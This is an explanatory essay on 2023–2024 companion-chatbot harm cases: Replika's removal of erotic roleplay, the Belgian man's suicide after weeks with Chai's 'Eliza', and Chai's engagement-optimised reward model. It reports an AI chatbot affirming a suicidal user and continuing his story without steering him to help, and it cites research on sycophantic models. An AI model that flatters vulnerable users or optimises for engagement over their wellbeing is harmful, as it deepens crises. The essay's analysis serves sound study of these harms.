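# Early companion-chatbot harm cases of 2023 and 2024, and why they were not read as a pattern until 2025

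## Companion chatbots and how separate incidents become a recognised pattern

A companion chatbot is designed to hold a continuing personal relationship with its user, as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. An assistant such as ChatGPT mostly answers questions and carries out tasks. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), companions differ from assistants in that they give empathetic rather than neutral replies, have no particular task to complete, and offer a long-term relationship rather than short-term help.

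The best-known cases of harm in 2023 and 2024 involved three companion chatbot apps, Replika, Chai and Character.AI. Newspapers, regulators and researchers mostly treated those cases separately, and officials began to see them as instances of one problem only in 2025. Whether this was too slow depends partly on how the apps work and partly on what it takes for separate incidents to count as a pattern.

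### How a companion chatbot produces a reply

All three apps run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, which assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far (the context). Software builds a reply by drawing one word from this distribution, adding it to the context and running the model again for the next word.

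The operator gives a chatbot its persona, meaning the name, character and manner it is supposed to keep, by placing text in the model's context before the user's first message. The user never sees this text, which briefly describes the part the chatbot is to play and usually includes sample dialogue. The same model can be given any number of personas. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company behind Chai, defines a "character" on the company's platform as the chatbot plus a prompt to respond as someone specific.

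The conversation so far follows the persona text, with the user's messages alternating with the model's. It grows with every turn, so the software eventually has to leave some of it out. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that keeps only the most recent messages in full. It stores older exchanges separately, each with a numerical code for its meaning. When a new message arrives, the system looks up the stored exchanges whose codes are closest, ignoring any below a fixed threshold of similarity. It adds these to the prompt along with the recent messages and a profile of the user. General chatbots now have something similar. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) distinguishes memories that the user has asked the chatbot to keep from those the provider's software infers from past chats. The apps of early 2023 may well have retained less than these systems described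 in 2026.

According to its help pages, Replika mixes scripted dialogue with the output of its language models. It also collects memories automatically and lets users add more by hand, and Replika advises them to upvote correct recollections to reinforce them.

To the user, all this seems like one person with a past. But the company controls most of the parts and usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can replace the model, rewrite the persona text or tighten the filter for every user at once. The companion can then behave differently the next morning, with the same name and face. Users may feel that the changed chatbot is no longer the same companion, which De Freitas and colleagues call identity discontinuity.

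### Why the replies agree and stay in character

A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. If that text describes a devoted girlfriend and contains two hundred messages from her, the most likely continuation is another message like them. Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, because each new exchange extends or overwrites the short description of its role at the start. Users can steer a chatbot, deliberately or without noticing, into a role its designers never intended. *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for people who make characters, warns that a character carefully written to play a word game may follow along if the user starts talking about something else.

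The chatbot's own messages are also in the context, and they seem to matter more than the user's. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) traced how delusional themes persist in conversations between people and chatbots. The people had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbot. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and it was long-lasting. The paper studied delusional conversations and was published three years after the first cases, so it can't establish what happened in any of them. But its finding fits the mechanism, in which a theme that has entered the transcript continues to influence the chatbot's replies.

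Training adds to this tendency. Replika explained in an undated post about safety that its model learns from users' upvotes, and that it "may start agreeing too much" because users upvote replies that agree with them. In the post's example, a user who types "I'm not good enough" may occasionally get agreement, because the model responds to the literal words where a friend would hear a request for comfort.

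Chai's engineers took a more direct approach. They trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further on novels because they had found that ordinary conversation data produced "bland and uninteresting responses". At each turn the system generated several candidate replies, four by default. A second, smaller model (the reward model) scored them for how engaging they were, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. To train the reward model, the team labelled millions of past replies automatically. In the simplest version a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, and later versions also took into account whether the user had requested a different reply. Irvine and colleagues report that the approach made conversations up to 70% longer in live tests, and that one version raised the share of new users still active after thirty days by about 30%.

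These labels did not directly depend on the content of the reply. A message that kept a frightened person typing counted as much as one that made somebody laugh. Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement, so we can't tell from their results how much more compliant the selection made Chai's characters. They do document what the company was selecting for in March 2023, the same month the Belgian death became public.

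There is better evidence on how readily general-purpose models agree with users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 of them and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These findings were not available in 2023, and the study did not test the companion apps of that year. Still, a company that optimises a chatbot for ratings or return visits will tend to produce one that agrees with users, even if it doesn't intend to.

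All of this becomes dangerous when the user is suicidal, because without a separate check, the chatbot treats a statement about wanting to die as part of the story and continues it. Replika's post shows that the company knew this. Its software sorted messages into five categories, one of them self-harm, and answered self-harm messages with text that staff had written in advance, to avoid "a rogue generated message".

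### Replika, Chai and Character.AI

The three apps sold different things. Replika gives each user one lasting companion. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded its parent company Luka, has said the idea came from a chatbot she made from the messages of a friend who died in 2015. Basic conversation is free, and a subscription ($19.99 a month, or about $70 a year) adds features such as making the companion a partner or spouse. De Freitas and colleagues report that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Replika requires users to be 18 or older and presents itself as no substitute for therapy.

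Chai works more like a feed, where users swipe through characters, many of them made by other users, and talk to whichever they like. William Beauchamp, a former quantitative trader, founded the company in Cambridge, England, and moved it to Palo Alto in 2022. Character.AI also relies on characters that its users write, often versions of celebrities or fictional figures. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied Replika), had built chatbots at Google. A funding round in March 2023 valued the company at about $1 billion.

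| | Replika | Chai | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened to the public | November 2017 | 2021 | September 2022 (beta) |
| Owner in 2023 | Luka | Chai Research | Character Technologies |
| What the user talks to | One lasting companion | Many characters, often user-made | Many characters, mostly user-made |
| Reported use, early 2023 | 2 million users, 250,000 paying | "Millions" of daily users | 65 million visits in January |
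| Active users, in De Freitas and colleagues | 2.5 million | 4 million | 28 million |

The early figures count different things and should not be compared with each other. Tong (2023), in the Reuters story *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reported the company's own count of users for Replika but the number of visits for Character.AI, which counts a returning user more than once. Chai gave its own figure only as "millions". The bottom row uses the same measure for all three apps, though De Freitas and colleagues published it in 2024. On that measure, Character.AI is far ahead of the other two.

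Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The bankruptcy court has yet to approve either deal and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

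### The ELIZA effect

People credited chatbots with understanding long before chatbots worked well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, created a program that played a psychotherapist and named it Eliza, after Eliza Doolittle in *Pygmalion*. The Guardian's *‘A certain danger lurks there’* describes how it applied simple rules to whatever the user typed. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program swapped the pronouns and returned the sentence. Weizenbaum liked to tell the story of his secretary, who tried the program and asked him to leave the room after two or three exchanges. An episode of the radio programme 99% Invisible includes a recording of him telling it.

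The tendency to read a mind into such a program is now called the ELIZA effect. (Chai's default chatbot, the one the Belgian man talked to, was also called Eliza.) Shanahan and colleagues discussed the effect in May 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had professed love to users that February. They called it "potentially very harmful" and wrote that a naive or vulnerable user who credits a chatbot with desires and feelings is open to emotional manipulation. So by the spring of 2023 there was a published account of how a companion chatbot might harm someone, but it was not evidence that one had. The terms for this distinction come from medicine and product safety.

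### From incident to failure class

An incident is a single event in which a product may have harmed someone. A case series is a set of similar incidents described together, without a comparison group. A signal is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm, but not strong enough to prove that it does. A failure class is a group of incidents with a common cause, so one incident is a reason to expect more.

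The drug thalidomide went through all of these stages. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Each baby born with malformed limbs was an incident, and a doctor who saw only one had little reason to suspect a pill. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that he had seen severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5%, and asked whether other readers had seen the same. That comparison made his cases a strong signal. Similar warnings from the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had already led Grünenthal to withdraw the drug that November. Later research tied the damage to a short period early in pregnancy, which made it a failure class because doctors could now say who was at risk and when.

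The detection lag is the time between a harm and its public recognition. For thalidomide injuries as a class, it was about four years, even though the injury was so unusual that a handful of cases stood out. Suicide is common enough that some users of any popular app will die by it whatever the app does, so a few deaths among millions of users are much harder to interpret.

### What "recognising a pattern" can mean

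Recognising a pattern involves at least three separate steps. The easiest is noticing a similarity, which a journalist does by mentioning two deaths in one article. Inferring a common cause is much harder. De Freitas and colleagues criticise earlier research on emotional dependence on these grounds, calling it "purely anecdotal". Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so strongly that its absence or change causes distress. People who are already struggling may be more likely to download a companion app, or a third factor, such as bereavement, may lead to both the distress and the download. Similar stories can't rule out either possibility, however many there are. A sudden change that the company imposes on everyone is more informative, because users did not choose its timing and researchers can compare them before and after.

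Another step is action, such as a regulator's order, a new law or a redesigned product, and it can come before anyone recognises a pattern. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The authority didn't need a theory of companion chatbots as a class to do this. Someone can also see that two cases are alike, and even suspect a shared cause, without having the power to act. "Not read as a pattern until 2025" might therefore be true of governments but false of a few reporters or academics, and the length of the detection lag depends on which step is taken as its end.

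By the date on which each became public, the three episodes are:

- February 2023: Replika removes erotic roleplay (ERP), a paid feature for sexual conversation with the chatbot, and users describe heartbreak and crisis.
- Late March 2023: the Belgian newspaper La Libre reports the suicide of a man after six weeks of conversations with Eliza on Chai, as retold in The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023).
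- October 2024: the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user who died by suicide that February, sues the company, which agrees to settle in January 2026 before any verdict.

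## Replika removes erotic roleplay, February 2023

In January 2023, the public complaints about sex on Replika came from users who didn't want it. In Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023), users described companions that turned conversations sexual unprompted. This happened even on free accounts, although the company sold romance as a paid extra. One man said his chatbot had tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop. Such complaints went back almost two years, according to Futurism, but many of the one-star reviews were only weeks old and may have followed a burst of strange advertising. PC Gamer had noticed the ads, which offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay", in late 2022.

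It's hard to say how common the unwanted messages were. Drexel University researchers later analysed more than 35,000 user reviews of the app, and the university's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes harassment by chatbots as a widespread and growing problem. But people who write reviews are not a random sample of users, so even this many reviews can't show what share of users received such messages.

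### The Italian order

Reporters had also tested how the app treated children, and their articles prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to look into the app. Its president used a power reserved for urgent cases to sign the resulting order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), and the Garante announced it the next day.

Most of the order concerns minors. The Garante found that anyone could open an account with a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not ask for an age, and it did not block users who said they were under 18. The two main app stores rated Replika as suitable for people over 17, but the company's terms barred only children under 13 and allowed older minors with a parent's permission. Reviewers in both stores complained of inappropriate sexual content.

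The order's other concern was "emotionally vulnerable individuals". Luka, Replika's parent company, advertised the app as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and manage stress. The Garante reasoned that these features could increase the risk to vulnerable users because they act on a person's mood. Before any of the three episodes became public, then, a regulator had officially said that a companion's emotional influence could itself be a hazard. The Garante did not develop the idea. Its powers cover personal data, and so the violations it listed were about data. The privacy policy explained too little, and Luka could not use a contract to justify processing children's data, since minors in Italy can't legally enter into one.

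The order required Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and to report within 20 days on what it had done. It did not require the company to remove sexual content for adults, in Italy or anywhere else.

### The change and the company's explanations

Within days, users around the world found that their companions would no longer take part in erotic roleplay. Vice reported that some chatbots replied to an advance with "let's change the subject" and that some seemed not to remember who the user was. Luka had not announced any change. The administrator of a Facebook group declared the feature "dead" and claimed to have heard this from the company. A few days later, the feature seemed to partly return. Vice's test companion mostly deflected sexual requests one Tuesday, then suggested a make-out session the next day. Users couldn't tell whether the change was permanent or deliberate.

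The removal also affected people who had never used the feature. Filters sometimes blocked affectionate messages with nothing erotic in them, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. One parent told other users that their non-verbal autistic daughter had noticed the difference. According to TheGamer, which repeated the account, the parent had to take the app away because the girl "misses her friend" too much.

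Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, in the app. He told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self" and that the worst part was the isolation, because he couldn't explain to anyone around him that he was grieving. Another user said the company had "lobotomized" his Replika. Moderators of the unofficial Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services with a message acknowledging users' "anger, grief, anxiety, despair" (quoted in Startup Daily). According to the blogger giovanh (2023), a list of such resources stayed pinned in the forum for weeks. The moderators evidently thought that some members were at risk, but nobody counted how many.

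The company was slow to explain the change. A Reddit account that appeared to belong to Eugenia Kuyda, the founder, announced "additional safety measures and filters" without describing them. In a later statement that giovanh reproduced, Kuyda wrote that the company could not put safety first and also give access to "unfiltered models". In remarks that The Decoder reported, she said users had begun to form romantic relationships with their companions around 2018, and the company had considered restricting this but decided not to after users said it helped with loneliness. Staff had scripted most of the emotional dialogue at first, but by 2023 a language model generated 80 to 90% of it. Kuyda said she did not see how to make such a system both unfiltered and safe for everyone.

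Kuyda told Tong that she was aiming for "PG-13 romance" and that the company had never promised adult content. But Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who by then ran another chatbot company, said Replika had put more emphasis on sexual roleplay once it saw that this sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that but conceded that the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures.

It is still unclear whether the Italian order caused the removal. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order, but Kuyda said the two were unrelated and that the filters had been in preparation long before. Her denial fits badly with a letter Luka sent to the Garante on 31 March 2023, about two weeks after Reuters published the denial, asking it to lift the order. According to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the steps Luka listed in connection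 with the order included limiting sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February. Luka was therefore citing the restriction as a reason to lift the order, though both accounts could be true if the company had already planned the filters and the order made it hurry.

### Restoration and fine

On the evening of Friday 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Kuyda announced on Facebook that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that many users had told her their companion's personality was gone, and that the only way to make up for it was "to give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer users would not get the option, and Replika would build a separate app for romantic relationships with help from psychologists. Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning and was delighted, but he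 worried that the developers would neglect the old version.

Less than a day after announcing the option, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). Many users could not yet have heard of the option by then. The figure would suggest that the people in distress were a small minority only if it had stayed that low.

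The Italian case took two more years. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions, including an age check at registration and a waiting period to stop a child from immediately trying again with a different birth date. In February 2024 it opened formal proceedings, and Luka did not reply. In its final decision, dated 10 April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It announced the fine in May in a press release titled *AI*.

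The Garante judged Luka on the app as it was on 2 February 2023. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking users' ages. Luka had claimed in 2023 that the app had an age check before the order. The Garante dropped its charges about children's consent because it accepted that Luka did not offer the service to minors. It also tested the newer age checks and found them easy to bypass. A child could register with a false birth date, enter the real one later and keep the account, and the waiting period did not work in a browser's incognito mode.

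None of this concerned the users who had lost their companions, most of whom were adults outside Italy. The 2025 decision supports its findings on the protection of minors by mentioning cases in foreign media of self-harm "associated with the use of the chatbot", but it gives no details. The 2023 order did not mention such cases. Luka has appealed. The same authority lost a similar case in March 2026, when a Rome court annulled its €15 million fine against OpenAI almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land.

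### How attached the users were

The most detailed evidence on users comes from five studies by De Freitas and colleagues. The first two measured how attached users were to their chatbots.

In Study 1, 101 Replika users recruited from Reddit rated their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand, an app and their Replika. For each one, they said how much they could count on it when things went wrong and how satisfied they were. They also showed how close they felt by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. Replika scored higher than everything except the family member on all three measures. According to the paper's abstract, users felt closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", which is a little stronger than the data support, since the survey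 asked about "your close friend".

The researchers acknowledge that these users were unusual. The users felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as they did to apps and brands, so weak friendships may partly explain why they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend. More than a third considered the chatbot their partner.

In Study 2, researchers asked 120 users to imagine that things such as their Replika, pet, car and favourite brand had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for the pet and 47 for the brand. The researchers asked about disappointment and frustration first, so that people would not use the mourning questions to express annoyance. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their car or favourite app as at losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more.

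But people often predict their own grief poorly, and these participants came from Replika's official Reddit and Discord channels, where Kuyda had helped post the survey. We can't tell from either study how an average user felt.

### What happened on the forums

In Study 3, De Freitas and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment. They collected all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names, and used a language model trained on tweets to label each post as positive, negative or neutral. They then compared posts from the 33 days before 3 February with posts from the 26 days starting on that date.

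| Average per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | 25% | 38% |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but much of that rise came from the forums getting four times as busy. The share of posts that were negative, which is a better measure of mood, rose by about half and stayed high for nearly a month.

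This could still have been a coincidence of the calendar, if people are simply gloomier in February. To check, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They calculated how much the negative share changed around 3 February 2023, did the same for 3 February 2022, when nothing special had happened, and subtracted one from the other:

$$(\text{after}_{2023} - \text{before}_{2023}) - (\text{after}_{2022} - \text{before}_{2022}) = 0.11 - (-0.01) = 0.12$$

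So the negative share rose by 12 percentage points more in 2023 than the season would explain. A second comparison used an ordinary update from June 2023, "Ask Replika", to check whether users complain after every change. The negative share fell by 4 points after that update, a difference of 15 points from the change after erotic roleplay was removed.

The method assumes that without the removal, 2023 would have looked like the comparison period. That seems reasonable for seasonal effects, but the Italian order and a wave of press coverage came in the same days as the removal, and the calculation can't separate their effects. Some of the new posters may have come because of the news. I still think the removal caused most of the rise, given what people wrote.

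The researchers read a random sample of 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone", rose from 4 before the removal (0.13% of all posts) to 63 after it (0.65%). Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many users wrote as angry customers, and far fewer wrote about despair.

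Someone who writes "I want to die" may be in danger or may be exaggerating, and a keyword search counts both alike. The 3,784 people who posted were about 0.2% of the 2 million users Replika claimed, and probably among the most attached. The figures therefore show that the removal upset a community and that some members described serious distress, but not how many users became ill or whether anyone came to physical harm. Vice, Tong, and De Freitas and colleagues report no deaths, which is one reason to ask whether the episode belongs with the two suicides.

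### Why a changed companion can feel like a lost one

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to identity discontinuity. Earlier psychology experiments had found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memories. Relatives of people with dementia seem to judge similarly. Replika's February update kept the companion's name and face but changed how it treated the user. A companion that had been affectionate for years now rebuffed every advance, and some users concluded that the partner they knew was gone.

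Study 4 tested this by randomly assigning 320 users of various companion apps to imagine either an update that changed nothing or one that made the companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 when nothing changed and 51 when the companion turned cold. If the company also offered a way back to the old version, as Replika eventually did, the average fell from 51 to 39, still far above the level for no change.

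In Study 5, another 302 users imagined that their companion had improved. Better language skills raised mourning only slightly, from 14 to 21, but an upgrade that let the companion be in love with more than 600 other users as well raised it to 40. An update can evidently hurt people without removing anything if it changes what the relationship seems to be.

Random assignment means the imagined updates caused the differences in the answers, which Study 3 could not establish for the real update. But the participants were reacting to a few sentences about a hypothetical companion. The evidence for identity discontinuity as the mechanism is weaker still. People who reported more mourning also tended to say the companion was no longer the same, but they answered both sets of questions at the same time, so the mourning could have influenced their judgment about identity.

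### Later disruptions

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay was the first of many such changes. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended companions that people were already using. It rates Replika's removal as high risk on three of its four criteria: the change took away something the relationship relied on, and the company gave users no warning and no help with the transition. The fourth criterion was whether the change was aimed at an especially vulnerable group, such as children.

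For 19 of the cases, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Their statistical model projected the earlier trend in mood forward and measured how far the mood jumped from that trend on the day of the change. The model also adjusted for the mood in three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for outside events.

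On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2 posts in 100 had done so before, about 2.2 in 100 would have done so afterwards. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The jump in the odds was 46% larger for changes that removed something central to the relationship than for other changes. That result is firmer, with a range of 10% to 91%. Lack of warning, which had angered Replika's users so much, made no detectable difference to the immediate jump, although 19 cases are too few to rule out a difference.

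Do and colleagues mostly studied changes that had already provoked visible complaints, so their averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update. Like De Freitas and colleagues, they measured what people wrote on forums and had no health records. Their study still makes it much harder to dismiss the Replika episode as peculiar to one app or one sexual feature.

In 2026 several large Chinese providers restricted or withdrew user-made companions as new national rules on humanlike AI services took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 89 posts about this on the social network RedNote, and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Many users had saved their conversations and tried to rebuild the companion elsewhere. The saved records often weren't enough to make it seem the same, because users also looked for a familiar way of speaking and a familiar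 attitude towards them. The study can't show how common this was, but it fits what Replika's users had described three years earlier, even though their companions' names, faces and accounts remained.

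## A Belgian man dies after six weeks with a Chai chatbot, March 2023

On 28 March 2023, four days after Replika offered its older users their former companions back, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot on the Chai app. Almost everything the public knows about the case comes from that article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), and the interviews that ran alongside it. The newspaper used the pseudonyms Pierre for the man and Claire for his widow, because she wanted to shield their two young children. She said his death was recent but would not give the date.

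The story reached the press because Claire's father emailed Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics of AI at Vlerick Business School, about his son-in-law. He had happened to see her discussing ChatGPT on a Flemish current affairs programme, where she said the public should be able to demand more accountability from the big technology companies. De Ketelaere met the family, put them in touch with La Libre and sat in on the two-hour interview. Nobody had been looking for deaths of this kind, and without that email this one would probably have stayed private.

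### Pierre's last two years

Pierre was a health researcher whose employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. Claire said that all had been well until about two years earlier. Then a publication fell short of his hopes, he put the thesis aside, and he began to read about climate change with his usual thoroughness. This became an obsession, and he withdrew from his family. He stopped believing that people could solve global warming and placed his hopes in technology, above all artificial intelligence. He also became very religious.

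About a year before Pierre started using the Chai chatbot, Claire was worried enough to push him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything. His crisis was well under way before he opened the app, so the chatbot can't have started it, although it may have made it worse.

When he started talking to Eliza, he told Claire it was a chatbot made by an American start-up, and she thought little of it. Over the following weeks he typed more and more frantically on his phone and laptop. Claire compared Eliza to a drug that he took morning and evening and could no longer do without. She and her relatives learned what the conversations were about only after his death, when they found them saved on his devices.

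### What was in the logs

La Libre's reporter read the conversations but printed only a few lines. The article mixes quotations from the logs, the reporter's impression of them, and Claire's account, and later retellings often did not distinguish between the three.

| Detail | Basis in La Libre's article |
|---|---|
| The chatbot replied that his wife and children were dead | Quoted from the logs |
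| It wrote that he loved it more than his wife, and that the two of them would live together in paradise | Quoted from the logs |
| It agreed with nearly all his reasoning, never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries | The reporter's reading of the logs |
| He raised the idea of sacrificing himself if it would save the planet | Claire's summary of the logs |
| He could no longer do without it | Claire's observation |
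| He would still be alive without it | Claire's judgement, which his psychiatrist reportedly shared |

The sacrifice is the detail most people remember, and it comes from Claire's paraphrase. She said that at some point the conversations took on a mystical tone, and that Pierre suggested giving his life if Eliza agreed to look after the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. La Libre did not print the passage or the chatbot's answer. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) nonetheless reported that the chatbot had seemed to encourage the idea.

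La Libre printed the last exchange in full. The chatbot asked Pierre about his wish to die and whether he still wanted to join it, and it never suggested that he speak to anyone. The messages contain no instruction to die, though the chatbot's questions are easy to read as encouragement. The messages also seem to refer to an earlier suicide attempt, during which Pierre said he had been thinking of Eliza. If so, he had already tried to kill himself at least once within the six weeks, though the article does not otherwise mention an attempt.

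Other journalists had doubts about how the story came out. Tim Verheyden of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT wrote in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023) that VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks. Before a planned interview with Claire, VRT sent questions to the AI expert acting as the family's intermediary. It asked whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he could have been psychotic, and whether he was taking medication that might affect his behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and said the point was to discuss how to prevent such deaths, not to examine Pierre's own case. VRT, by then no longer welcome, dropped the interview. Verheyden thought the published excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre, and that somebody was pushing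 very hard for "a narrative that is just a little too simple".

The family had every right to refuse such questions, but the answers would have been the most important evidence for judging what the chatbot contributed. They never became public, nor did Pierre's real name, the date of his death, his medical history or most of the logs. Nobody outside the company could check which version of the model he had used or what persona text it had been given. Vice's reporters found several user-made chatbots called Eliza besides the app's default one.

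Claire is convinced that her husband would be alive without Eliza. She knew him better than anyone and had watched him during those weeks, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. She was also judging soon after losing him, with conversations in front of her that would horrify any reader. The psychiatrist agreed with her, but La Libre reports this in one sentence without giving the reasoning, so it carries less weight. The logs support the narrower conclusion that he repeatedly told the chatbot about the danger he was in, and it carried on with the story.

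### A model that was not ChatGPT

La Libre's article at first described Eliza as using "ChatGPT technology", and other outlets repeated this. The Brussels Times published a correction the next day because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not developed the technology. Eliza ran on Chai's version of GPT-J, which a group called EleutherAI had built to be a free counterpart to OpenAI's older GPT-3, and OpenAI had no say in how Chai adapted it.

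The error was understandable, since ChatGPT was four months old and the only chatbot most readers had heard of, but it changed what the death seemed to be about. In an editorial published the same day, *S'approprier l'intelligence artificielle et l'encadrer*, Lovens (2023) recounted the rise of ChatGPT, mentioned Pierre's suicide, and then discussed the tendency of ChatGPT and its imitators to make things up. A month later, The Markup opened an article about trust in chatbots with the same death. Neither piece was mainly about the dangers of a product sold as a friend, which differ from those of one that gives wrong answers to questions.

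De Ketelaere, who had read the logs, was also unsure what kind of system it was. In an interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she said that the early exchanges were ordinary, but that exclamation marks and remarks such as "Work sucks" made her suspicious. She concluded that somebody was having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She then followed online discussions among people who built characters for the platform, one of whom used the name "Pervert Bully", and learned that they could not type replies live but could load a character with samples of human dialogue. She still spoke of human manipulation and of the "dark web".

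Chai was in fact available in Apple's and Google's app stores, and the style that alarmed De Ketelaere could have arisen without a prankster. A model trained further on novels and given a persona and some sample dialogue will write in an excitable style. The cause matters a good deal in judging whether more deaths were to be expected. Malicious character-makers would have been a problem for one loosely run platform, but if Eliza's replies came from ordinary training and an ordinary persona, any company that built companions the same way could expect similar conversations.

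### What Chai optimised

Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that blaming the underlying model would be inaccurate because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work. Irvine and colleagues at Chai described much of this work in a paper published that same month, including the reward model that picked the most engaging of several candidate replies.

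The team took its general approach from InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI had used people's rankings of replies to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. Chai kept the idea of learning from feedback but changed the goal. It judged its chatbots by four measures:

- the average length of a conversation;
- how often users asked for a different reply;
- the ratings, from one to four stars, that the app requested for 5% of replies;
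- the share of new users who were still active after a given number of days.

All four are about use or satisfaction, and none is about how users were doing.

One experiment compared three definitions of a good reply over thirty days. When the reward model favoured replies that the user answered, conversations grew 24% longer and retention rose by 12% compared with using no reward model. When it favoured replies that the user answered without asking for a replacement, conversations grew by 17% and retention rose by 30%. Irvine and colleagues regarded retention as the measure that companies ultimately care about, so the aim was to have people come back day after day, not simply to keep them typing in one sitting.

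The paper's appendix shows how unusual somebody like Pierre was. On 25 October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations in which the user had replied at least once. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) had more than 500 messages, and 0.1% (roughly 530) had more than 5,000.

These few enormous conversations caused a statistical problem. Irvine and colleagues found that the number of conversations with $n$ messages fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-1.8}$. To calculate an average length, one multiplies each length by how common it is and adds up the results:

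$$\sum_n n \cdot n^{-1.8} = \sum_n n^{-0.8}$$

This sum grows without limit as longer conversations are included, so the average for any one day would depend mostly on a few extreme users. That makes it useless for comparing two versions of a chatbot. The team therefore left out every conversation with more than 100 messages.

That was a sensible way to get a stable number, but it also removed the heaviest users from one of the company's main measures just as their use became extreme. The man talked with the chatbot morning and evening for six weeks, which must have come to far more than 100 messages, unless the software counted them as many separate conversations.

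However, the same users probably had a large influence on the reward model. Its training data contained one entry for every chatbot reply, so a conversation of 5,000 messages supplied about 2,500 entries and a conversation of ten messages supplied about five. The paper mentions no correction for this. Without one, users with very long conversations had a disproportionate effect on what the model learned to score as engaging.

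In most of the later tests, the reward model scored each reply using only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or about 200 words. A system like that cannot distinguish a passing dark remark from the end of a six-week decline. Doubling the amount of text made no measurable difference to conversation length, and the team saw no reason to include more.

It's uncertain how much of this applied to Pierre. Chai was testing different versions on different groups of users at the time, and he may have talked to one without a reward model, so the paper can't explain any particular message he received.

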